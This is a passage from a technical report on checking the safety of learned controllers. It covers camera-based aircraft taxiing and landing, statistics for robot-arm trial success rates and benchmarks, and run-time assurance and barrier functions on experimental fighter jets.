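Scarbro and Mangal therefore estimate the error rates separately for each true state, because the controller does not affect those. Their shield, a program that can block the controller's actions, tracks how likely the aircraft is to be in each state, given the network's reports so far. It expresses each likelihood as a range because the error rates come from limited data, and it allows an action only if the action is safe enough in the worst case. In their worked example, the probability that the aircraft is in a state where an action is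 safe lies between 54% and 87%, so a shield with a 60% threshold blocks the action. The version with a full guarantee was too slow for their largest test problems. The ranges account for the limited number of images, but fog could push the true error rates well outside them.

Developers can check whether the safety guarantee still applies before using the system somewhere new, but they need data from that environment first. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use such data to calculate the probability that the system's error rates fall within the ranges assumed in the safety analysis. If the probability is low, the old guarantee may not apply. They tested this on simple simulated tasks rather than taxiing.

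### Landing and taxiing systems in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems for landing by camera check the network's output against the geometry of the runway. A network marks points such as the four runway corners in the image, and a conventional program calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. Four corners give eight coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in position and orientation, so one misplaced corner will usually be inconsistent with the others. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses such inconsistencies to reject faulty outputs, with a method adapted from satellite navigation receivers.

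*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) then calculates how wrong the position could be if a faulty point escapes detection. Both calculations need a realistic uncertainty for each point, and *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) adds one to a trained network without retraining it. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025), a study with Airbus researchers, instead uses conformal prediction to enlarge the box a network draws around the runway so that it contains the whole runway with a chosen probability.

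The geometric check has the advantage of not requiring a definition of a valid image. It can still miss an error that affects all the points consistently, such as when the network marks the corners of a parallel taxiway. TaxiNet's two outputs cannot be checked this way because neither can be calculated from the other.

*Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (Prince, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer taxiing system that compares the camera image with a map. A trained network picks out centrelines, hold-short lines and pavement in the image. A conventional program draws what the camera should show from several candidate positions and compares these drawings with the network's output. It combines the result with measured speed and heading to estimate the aircraft's position on the airport, with a margin of error.

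In 60 simulated test runs, the median error in the estimated position was 7 centimetres across the taxiway and just under 2 metres along it. But in nine runs, the estimate was still off by at least 10 metres at the end. Most of these failures happened on long straight stretches with no markings in view, where the expected image looks the same from many positions. In one example, the system reported a small margin of error around the wrong position.

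Prince and colleagues corrected the margins using separate training runs. Afterwards, the share of true positions inside a margin differed from the stated share by about 4.5 percentage points on average, and by 9 at worst. These figures pool all the runs, so the many accurate runs can offset one whose margins are wrong throughout. All the images came from a simulator set between 9 am and 3 pm, which excludes the early morning, when TaxiNet had consistently failed.

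## General-purpose robot arms: measuring success by repeated trials

The engineers who tested TaxiNet could list runway positions, times of day and types of weather. A general-purpose robot arm has to follow any instruction in any room, so nobody can write such a list for it. The networks that control these arms can also have billions of weights, too many for the proof methods that worked for collision avoidance. Developers therefore rely mostly on repeated trials, giving the robot a task many times and counting how often it succeeds.

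### From an instruction to a movement

Most such arms, including the one that dropped the soup on the floor, run a vision-language-action model (VLA). *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google started with a network that had already learned from images and text on the web. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that RT-2 expressed robot movements as pieces of text, so the network could learn to produce them the same way as words.

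Many newer models have a separate part for movement. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence with about five billion weights. Four billion belong to a vision-language model, which processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the result to produce an action chunk, a short series of commands for the arm.

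The action expert starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they form a plausible movement. This method, called flow matching, suits tasks that have more than one good solution. Suppose the arm passes a bottle on the left in half the training examples and on the right in the other half. A network trained to minimise its average error would move the arm down the middle and hit the bottle, whereas flow matching can produce a movement that passes on one side. Because the starting numbers are random, the same scene and instruction can lead to different movements on different runs, so one success does not guarantee another.

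The robot carries out a series of commands before it looks again. In the public configuration of an earlier model, π0.5, the series is 50 commands long, according to *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026). At 20 commands a second, the rate in the paper's main simulator, the arm acts on the same images for 2.5 seconds.

### Practice after imitation

VLAs first learn to move by imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, and training adjusts the network to reproduce the recorded movements. Kadam and Parsa report about 10,000 hours of robot data for π0, the first model in Physical Intelligence's series. Imitation works less well once the robot makes a mistake. A slightly misplaced grip puts the arm in a position that skilled operators seldom reached, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

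Reinforcement learning lets a robot learn from its own attempts. One such method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's attempts and corrections by experts. Developers train a value function to estimate how well an attempt is going. They use it to calculate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. If the estimated chance of success is 60% before a grasp and 80% after it, the grasp's advantage is 0.2. The policy receives the advantage as an extra input during training. When the robot is in use, developers set that input to a high value so that the policy produces the better actions.

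π0.7 applies the same idea to whole recordings. People label each one with a quality score from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, so even failures become useful training data. Developers can then ask the trained model for quality 5 and no mistakes.

The gains from practice are large. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), average success over four real tasks rose from 43.4% after imitation to 75.1% after reinforcement learning. Success on a task with a cup rose from 33.3% to 83.3%, but the robot still failed a task called Push-T about half the time. Kadam and Parsa report that RECAP more than doubled the work rate and roughly halved the failures on its hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso. *WCM* (2026) found that RECAP also produced more successes per hour at folding towels, cleaning a stovetop and picking up moving sushi, partly because the robot paused less often.

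### Results in late 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable VLA. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives these success rates:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
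| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

DeepMind reported improvements of 30% to 100% across more than 200 tasks, depending on the type of task. Dotson (2026), in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*, presents this range as the success rate, but 智东西 describes it as a relative gain. On the second reading, a robot whose success rate rose from 10% to 20% would have improved by 100%.

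The previous version, from July, could control a whole humanoid (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Its results depended heavily on the task. *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* (humanoid.guide) lists success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb with a five-fingered hand and 36% for screwing one in.

The most practical result came from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate. A second model tracked the overall job. DeepMind did not disclose how many trials there were, how long the task took or how fast the line ran.

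### What 18 successes in 20 trials show

Nobody can tell how precise the 96% is without knowing the number of trials. A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials has a measured success rate of 90%, but its true rate may be higher or lower. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 68% to 99%. If the true rate were 68.3%, the robot would succeed 18 or more times in 20 only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 98.8%, the robot would succeed 18 or fewer times just as rarely.

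The table shows how the interval narrows with more trials. The two 96% results are hypothetical. The last row comes from *TurboVLA* (2026), which tested a small VLA on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

| Successes | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 24 of 25 | 96% | 80% to 99.9% |
| 480 of 500 | 96% | 93.9% to 97.5% |
| 1,952 of 2,000 | 97.6% | 96.8% to 98.2% |

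Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many trials. Small samples are just as weak for comparing two robots. For example, if one robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and another in 14 of 20, they have eight failures between them. Two equally good robots would split eight failures at least this unevenly about 24% of the time by chance.

The meaning of the success rate also depends on what counts as a trial. If each bracket were a separate trial with a 96% success rate, and mistakes were independent, the robot would correctly fill a container of ten brackets only 66% of the time.

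### No failures and the rule of three

A run without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the robot fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the robot fails at most 1% of the time. One failure in the 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%, and the tester would need roughly 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

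The same rule applies to hours of operation. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and showing this would take about three billion hours without a failure. One robot would have to run continuously for more than 340,000 years, or 10,000 robots for 34 years.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, used this kind of calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) to argue that testing cannot show ultra-high reliability. They also examined a possible shortcut, extrapolating from the falling number of failures as engineers fix bugs, but found that it still requires far too much testing.

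The other shortcut is to run separately written versions of a program side by side. If two versions each failed once in 32,000 hours, independently of the other, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But testers would need billions of hours to confirm that the failures are independent at that level. Independence is especially doubtful for VLAs, because two models that learn from the same demonstrations are likely to share the same gaps.

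Butler and Finelli were writing about ordinary software, so their argument is not specific to neural networks. For written code, engineers supplement tests with reviews, traceability and structural coverage. They have much less to add for a VLA, so its safety case has to rely more on trials, which Butler and Finelli showed are too weak as evidence for the most demanding targets.

Testing can support more modest targets. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would need 125 days without a dangerous failure to support a limit of one per million hours. But the developer would have to leave the weights unchanged throughout, because hours logged before an update no longer count directly towards the limit. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announced a service for adapting the company's models to customers' robots, presents rapid updates to those models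 as an advantage.

### Independent trials in the right conditions

All these figures assume the trials are independent. Suppose a team runs 300 trials without a failure, in 15 sessions of 20, and the outcome depends entirely on the lighting, which stays the same throughout a session. The 300 trials then amount to only 15 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 18% instead of 1%.

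The trials must also represent the conditions of use. If a condition makes up 5% of real use and the robot fails half the time in it, that condition adds 2.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A tester who never includes the condition will not discover these failures, even after a million trials.

A high success rate over repeated trials can be misleading if the trials are nearly identical, as some are in LIBERO. In ten of its tasks, the robot has to pick up a particular object from 50 starting arrangements. Ide and colleagues found that in six of these tasks the object is in exactly the same place in all 50 arrangements, and in the other four it moves by at most 1.9 centimetres. TurboVLA succeeded in all 500 trials, so the rule of three limits its failure rate to 0.6%, but only for arrangements like these.

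They moved the object by 4 to 12 centimetres and tested five other models. To avoid impossible positions, they kept only the 27 of 50 conditions in which a separate VLA succeeded at least 75% of the time.

| Model | Success in standard positions | Success in new positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 87.3% | 12.9% |
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| SmolVLA | 94.3% | 36.9% |
| SmolVLA-LP | 98.5% | 61.0% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |

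π0.5 and X-VLA are almost equal on the standard test and 67 percentage points apart on the new one. More trials in the standard positions would have produced narrower intervals around two nearly identical numbers.

Adapting a model to one job can create the same problem. Ide and colleagues retrained π0.5 on extra demonstrations of single tasks. On one task, its success rate stayed at 100% in the standard positions but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% in the new positions. A customer who adapts a general model and then tests it only at its usual workstation would miss such a loss.

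### Benchmarks that change the scene

Several benchmarks now vary the test conditions systematically. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, covering seven kinds of change. Kadam and Parsa report that changing the camera angle or the robot's starting pose reduced success from about 95% to under 30%. In LIBERO-PRO, which also modifies the LIBERO tasks, moving the objects slightly reduced π0's success rate from above 90% to zero. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) generates scenes automatically, like a fuzzer, varying the surrounding objects, lighting, camera position and instruction wording. It found that the seven models tested were not robust enough for practical use.

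Unlike neuron coverage, these benchmarks give developers a list of failures and the understandable conditions under which they occur. If success falls when the camera moves, a developer can fix the camera in place or collect images from other angles. But the lists include only changes that somebody thought to test, much like the bins used to measure coverage of operating conditions.

The benchmarks can also have faults. LIBERO-Plus added technical parameters to the instructions of 84.7% of its variants, so a robot might be told to put the soup in the basket "followed by view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". When Ide and colleagues removed the extra text, SmolVLA-LP's success on the object tasks rose from 7.3% to 59.0%. Eight of the ten models changed by at most 8.2 percentage points, so the fault also distorted comparisons between models. π0 led SmolVLA-LP by 36.5 points with the extra text but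 trailed it by 12.4 points without it.

When the team gave SmolVLA-LP instructions for a different task in the same scene, it usually carried out the new task, so it had not simply failed to understand language. Yet adding two neutral words to ordinary instructions reduced its success on the object tasks by 76 points.

The number of commands a robot executes between observations also affects its success rate. When π0.5 executed ten commands instead of 50, its success in the new positions rose from 40.2% to 89.5%. X-VLA, tested on a different simulated robot, showed the opposite effect, with 0% success at five commands and 94% at 30. Ide and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the starting positions, the exact instruction and the number of commands with every success rate. All of their own tests ran in simulation, so the effects may differ in size on real robots.

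### Fair comparisons on real robots

Trials on real robots avoid the simulator's errors, but the people who run them can bias the results. An evaluator who knows which policy is new may set up its trials a little more favourably, or be more willing to count a cup that lands on its side as a success.

The Toyota Research Institute tried to remove this bias in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Evaluators ran the policies in random order without knowing which one was running. The study included about 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones, usually with 50 real trials for each policy and task. Even 50 trials leave the success rate uncertain, since 45 successes give a confidence interval from 78% to 97%.

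The institute's researchers also used sequential tests, which let a team check the results as they come in and stop early. With an ordinary test, a team that checks for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as it finds one, will wrongly find a difference between two equally good policies about 14% of the time. A sequential test uses stricter thresholds, so the total risk stays at 5% however often the team checks. Stopping early saves trials when one policy is clearly better.

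RoboArena spreads the work over seven institutions that all use the same type of robot. Evaluators there compare two policies without knowing which is which. Kadam and Parsa report that more than 600 such comparisons ranked the policies more accurately than a single central evaluation did. A standard way to turn such comparisons into a ranking gives each policy a strength, so that

chance that A beats B = a / (a + b)

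where a and b are the two strengths. If A is three times as strong as B, and B twice as strong as C, then A should beat C six times out of seven, even if nobody has compared them directly.

RoboArena's ranking is more representative than results from one laboratory because it draws on varied rooms and evaluators. But a ranking doesn't include a failure rate, and the top-ranked policy may still be far too unreliable for the job. AutoEval reduces the human labor in trials by judging success and resetting the scene automatically. It can run day and night, and its scores closely match those from trials run by people.

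### Tests inside simulators

Simulators make it practical to run large numbers of trials. SimplerEnv copies the appearance and control behaviour of particular real robots, and Kadam and Parsa report a strong correlation between results in its scenes and results in reality. Each new scene takes work to copy.

A learned video simulator avoids most of that work. A network receives an image of the scene and the robot's commands, and predicts the next images. The policy reacts to those images, the network predicts what follows, and at the end a person or another model judges whether the task succeeded. The video can look convincing but get the physics wrong, for example by showing a slippery cup staying in the gripper when it would fall. Singh's audit of the learned ANYmal simulator gives reason for caution, because more accurate predictions of motion often came with policies that could not walk.

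The evidence is uneven. DreamGen Bench scores video models, and its scores correlate with the success of policies trained on the models' videos. GE-Sim runs policies inside a generated world. According to Kadam and Parsa, nobody had yet checked either against real robots. Google DeepMind checked its own simulator in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The simulator predicted which versions were better and which changes to the scene would reduce performance most.

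A simulator that ranks policies correctly is useful for choosing between versions, but a safety case needs the failure rate itself. For example, a simulator could rank three policies correctly while giving them success rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, when in reality they succeed 80%, 90% and 95% of the time.

A tester can correct the rate by running some trials both ways from the same starting scene:

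estimated real rate = rate in the simulator + average of (real result − simulated result)

Each result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose the robot really succeeds 80% of the time, the tester can run unlimited simulated trials, and the simulator mistakes failures for successes as often as successes for failures. If the real and simulated results disagree in 10% of the pairs, 100 real trials with the correction estimate the success rate as precisely as 160 without it. If they disagree in 20%, the correction adds more noise than it removes, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulator. The correction also helps little with very rare failures, because the real trials are unlikely to contain any.

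### Weighting failures by expected use

An average success rate depends on the mix of tasks. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested several policies on a low-cost arm. Every policy succeeded in 70% to 95% of trials at moving a pen, but in at most 10% of trials at sorting objects by colour. A robot with success rates of 90% and 5% on these two tasks would average 47.5% if it did them equally often, and 81.5% if nine tenths of its work were moving pens.

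The expected mix is the operational profile, which software engineers have long used to estimate reliability. For each condition i, they multiply the share of use by the failure rate:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of use)ᵢ × (failure rate)ᵢ

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, adapted this to neural networks that classify inputs. (This is not the Dong who studied neuron coverage.) Their method divides the possible inputs into small regions, estimates how often the network misclassifies inputs in each one, and weights these estimates by how often the network is expected to encounter each region in use. They tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle.

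Their method estimates reliability, which a search for failures cannot do. The adversary that toppled ANYmal every time did not show that the robot usually falls, because it searched for the worst disturbances. Dong and colleagues therefore separate testing to find faults from testing to assess reliability.

An operational profile also helps a tester decide where more trials are needed. If wet dishes make up 5% of a kitchen robot's work and it has handled them ten times without a failure, its failure rate with them could still be as high as 26%. Wet dishes alone could therefore add up to 1.3 percentage points to the overall failure rate, enough to exceed a 1% target.

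The reliability estimate is accurate only if the profile matches how the robot is actually used. A factory can count how often each part arrives, but the maker of a general-purpose arm does not know what people will ask it to do at home. A profile also weights failures by how often they occur and ignores how much harm they cause. If handing someone a knife is one task in a thousand, a robot that always does it dangerously loses only 0.1 percentage points of reliability.

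### Checking what the robot did along the way

A robot can swing a cup past someone's face and still put it in the sink. To catch this, testers can write rules about the whole movement and check recordings against them. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots whose internal workings the regulator cannot see. It expresses the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time, such as "the speed always stays below the limit" or "the robot slows down within two seconds".

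As in the search for TaxiNet's failures, each recording gets a score for each rule, which is negative if the robot broke it. Suppose a robot carrying a cup must never tilt it by more than 20 degrees, and its largest tilts in four runs are 12, 18, 26 and 35 degrees. The scores are 8, 2, −6 and −15. ROVER summarises them with three numbers:

- the total, here −11
- the worst score, here −15
- the average of the negative scores, here −10.5

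The third number, the average violation, can be misleading. If retraining reduces the tilts to 12, 14, 17 and 35 degrees, the total improves to 2 and the worst score stays the same. No run got worse, but the average violation worsens from −10.5 to −15 because it no longer includes the mild violation.

Sakano and colleagues tested ROVER on a driving policy for the video game Mario Kart and on a small mobile robot, using six rules in total. They used the scores to change the rewards and then retrained the policies. The share of runs that satisfied the rules rose by 43.8% on average. The total improved for every rule, but the worst score and the average violation improved for only three of the six. On a real robot, compliance with a rule about smooth driving improved by 27%.

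Testers could also use such rules as a partial oracle for a robot arm if the recordings include the positions of people and objects. Sakano and colleagues acknowledge that ROVER does not address coverage or rare events. In the Mario Kart study, they recorded 100 runs in one unchanging scene, so the runs differed only because of the policy's randomness. Even if all 100 had satisfied a rule, that would have shown only that the violation rate in that scene was probably below about 3%.

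## Fighter aircraft flown by trained controllers: safety limits enforced in flight

Developers can rarely run enough trials to show that a trained controller is safe, but they can add ordinary software that overrides it before it does harm. The US Air Force does this on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 fighter used to test experimental controllers. The safeguards work the same way whichever controller is flying, so nobody has to understand the network inside it.

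### Trained agents in real fighters

DARPA began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to develop agents (controllers that also choose tactics) for close-range air combat. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes their first flights on the X-62A, in December 2022. Agents from four developers flew against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons. The flights had no major problems, but some results differed from those in simulation.

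The X-62A made 21 test flights for ACE between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, an average of almost 4,800 lines per flight. The agents flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and progressing to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in just over a second.

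A safety pilot on board could disengage the agent, and Kohler reports that no pilot had to do so during the dogfights. This is weak evidence about the agents themselves. Even after 21 flights without an intervention, the true rate at which pilots need to intervene could be as high as 13% of flights, and that limit would hold only if the software had stayed the same throughout.

The stronger evidence concerns the aircraft's "safety trips", a system that engineers proved in the late 1990s and left unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for machine learning. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said this made every test "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal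 F-16 flying.

Automatic ground collision avoidance follows the same principle, as *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Engineers developed it for human pilots, who can lose consciousness in hard turns.

Other fighters have since flown with trained agents. The German company Helsing (2025) trained an agent called Centaur using reinforcement learning through self-play, in which the agent practises against versions of itself. Saab (2025), which makes the Swedish Gripen E, reports that Centaur controlled one in three flights, the first on 28 May 2025, and signalled to the pilot when to fire. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that by the third flight its opponent was a crewed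 Gripen D. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

In November 2026, Saab announced that an in-house AI agent had also flown the Gripen E in beyond-visual-range combat scenarios (Singsit, 2026, *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*). *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen* (Sällström, 2026) reports that the technology could later advise pilots or control uncrewed aircraft, which would have no safety pilot on board.

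The X-62A has meanwhile taken on harder tasks. The Aviationist (2026) describes more than 100 test points with a missile-evading agent, which developers could update on the aircraft within hours. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents using an infrared sensor intercepted airborne targets 27 times over eight flights in April 2026. That month the school also tested rules that stop an agent from exceeding limits set by the user (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The pilot switches between human and AI control, and the aircraft's core software is unchanged.

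These numbers measure what the agents can do. To judge the safeguards, an engineer would also need to know how often they intervened and whether they did so in time.

### Run-time assurance step by step

The general method is called run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. It runs through the same steps many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
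2. A monitor estimates the state of the system and checks whether a backup controller could still keep it safe after that action.
3. If so, a switch lets the action through. Otherwise, the switch gives control to the backup.
4. The backup, which is simple enough to verify, brings the system to a safe condition, such as level flight or a standstill.
5. The switch returns control to the network once there is enough margin.

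ASTM F3269, a standard for uncrewed aircraft first published in 2017, describes this arrangement and calls the untrusted part the "complex function". Cofer explains in his 2020 presentation that if the US Federal Aviation Administration accepted the monitors and the architecture, developers could keep changing the complex function without having the aircraft certified again. That would suit a programme like ACE, which rewrote thousands of lines of code between flights.

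Cofer also describes a trial on an aircraft that taxied by camera. The team deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and then tested it at 4 pm. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network. One relied on GPS, one on conventional image processing and one on measured acceleration, and the system used whichever estimate had the least uncertainty. The system could slow or stop the aircraft. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids needless stops on the runway. In the cases shown, the monitors kept the aircraft safe even though the network was useless.

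### The barrier condition

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed, which is well before the accident itself. Control engineers express this with a safety function h(x), where x is the state of the system. The state is safe if h(x) is zero or more. A controller keeps it there if it always satisfies the barrier condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The engineer chooses α, a positive constant. The condition allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If α is 1 per second, h can lose at most 63% of its value in any second, so it never becomes negative.

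Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at speed v, and its brakes can slow it by 4 metres per second every second. It needs v²/8 metres to stop. If d is its distance from the wall, the safety function is the distance left over after full braking:

h = d − v²/8

The robot's acceleration a changes v, and therefore h. With α at 1 per second, the barrier condition works out as

a ≤ 4 × (h/v − 1)

The table applies this to a robot moving at 4 metres per second, which needs 2 metres to stop.

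| Distance to the wall | h | What the condition allows |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 6 m | Accelerating by up to 2 m/s² |
| 6 m | 4 m | Keeping the same speed |
| 4 m | 2 m | Braking at 2 m/s² or harder |
| 2 m | 0 m | Full braking at 4 m/s² |

If the network asks to accelerate at a distance of 4 metres, the safety software replaces the request with braking at 2 m/s². If the network is already braking that hard, the software changes nothing. Because h includes the stopping distance, the condition never requires more than 4 m/s², which the brakes can always deliver. If h were just the distance to the wall, it would still be positive half a metre away, when the robot could no longer stop.

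### A barrier function on the X-62A

A fighter has no brakes to stop it in mid-air, so its equivalent of the stopping distance is a whole manoeuvre. Singletary and colleagues built a system called Guardrails that repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft made a level 180-degree turn from its current state. The value of h is the smallest margin to any limit during that predicted turn, provided that the aircraft can complete the turn. Guardrails then blends two commands instead of switching abruptly:

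command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−β × h)

The constant β determines how early the backup starts to take over. With a β of 0.01 per foot, for example, the backup would supply 5% of the command when the margin is 300 feet, 37% at 100 feet and all of it at zero.

The team tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 scenarios over five flights. The limits were a g-force between 0.2 and 4, an altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and a geofence (a boundary around the permitted airspace). A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits, in one case repeatedly for ten minutes. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and the geofence.

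The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, although Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. Their software limited the commanded g-force, but the aircraft overshot the command because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The mathematical guarantee applies to this model, and the flights are the evidence that the model is close enough to the real aircraft. An extra margin on the g-limit would probably have prevented the overshoots.

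No trained agent controlled the aircraft during these flights. The pilot's attacks were a severe test, but a network might find a combination of commands that a pilot would not try, as the adversary that toppled ANYmal did. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) did place a related safety system around a network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation, and the network's task was to hold a heading, altitude and speed.

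### What code coverage can check again

The monitor, switch and backup are ordinary programs, so engineers can trace them to requirements and measure their structural coverage. Suppose the backup takes over if the margin is too small, if the position signal is lost or if the pilot presses a button. Four tests are enough for MC/DC: one in which none of these conditions is true, and three in which exactly one is true. If a test is missing, the coverage tool shows which condition is untested.

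This part of the safety case does not require a coverage measure for the network, because it allows for any command the network might output. Retraining the network also does not invalidate the tests of the monitor.

But the argument covers only the dangers the monitor checks for. An agent can stay within every flight limit and still attack the wrong aircraft. In the 2025 Gripen flights, Centaur only advised the pilot when to fire, so a person still made that decision. Run-time assurance also doesn't show that the network performs its task well.

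Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can for an altitude limit, because the monitor only has to compare the measured altitude with the limit. A robot that must not hit people needs a monitor that can detect people, and the best available method may be another trained network, which would also lack an equivalent of code coverage.

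### When the monitor or the backup fails

A monitor is only as good as its estimate of the state. Suppose the robot approaching the wall at 4 metres per second uses a simple switch that starts braking only when h reaches zero. If its sensor overestimates the distance by 1 metre, the robot starts braking 1 metre from the wall and hits it at 2.8 metres per second. It hits the wall at the same speed if the sensor is accurate but a wet floor halves its deceleration.

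The danger is greater if the monitor and the network share a sensor, because a single sensor error then affects both. The taxiing trial avoided this by using GPS and measured acceleration. When an agent follows another aircraft by infrared, it is harder to get an independent estimate of the target's position. Detectors for unfamiliar images can flag a doubtful estimate but cannot correct it.

Engineers also have to define every danger in advance. Guardrails enforced its limits on g-force, altitude and position, but the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests because no limit prevented it. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

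Safety limits that involve other aircraft depend on assumptions about how those aircraft move. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft in formation behind a lead aircraft. It requires safety only for "reasonable" movements of the lead aircraft and excludes hostile ones, so its assumptions would not cover an opponent in a dogfight.

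For many robots, the hardest requirement to meet is that a safe action always exists. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but a walking robot that cuts its motors falls over, possibly onto someone. In the earlier example of the rod on a cart, if the rod is one metre long and the cart can accelerate at no more than 2 metres per second squared, no controller can stop a motionless rod from falling if it leans more than about 12°, because gravity pulls it over faster than the cart can correct. If the rod is already tipping at 0.3 radians per second, the limit is about 6°.

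The monitor must therefore intervene before the robot reaches such a state, and earlier still if the backup is less capable than the network. A trained walker might recover from a stumble that a simple balancing program could not recover from, but the monitor must prevent that stumble because it may not rely on the network to recover. The robot loses some of the agility that the network was trained to provide.

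The final backup on the X-62A is a human pilot, so the safety trips only have to keep the aircraft stable until the pilot takes over. An uncrewed aircraft or a humanoid robot needs an automatic backup that works for as long as the danger lasts.

Even a good backup can cause trouble if it takes over and hands back control too often. Near a limit, the backup moves the system away, the monitor returns control to the network, and the network steers toward the limit again. In a loop that runs 20 times a second, this could happen several times a second, with a jerk each time. A common remedy is to return control only at a larger margin. For example, the backup might take over when h falls to zero and hand back control when h reaches 1 metre. Blending makes the transitions smoother, but the X-62A still bounced gently up and down near its altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them. A stronger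 backup would have reduced the bouncing but left the pilot with less control.

### Safety nets for networks with a known right answer

The term "safety net" can also mean, more narrowly, a network combined with a table of corrections for its known mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues built such nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two open-source collision-avoidance systems, in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). They ran each trained network at every grid point of the original tables and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. In use, the program first looks up the situation in the table of corrections and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

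| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
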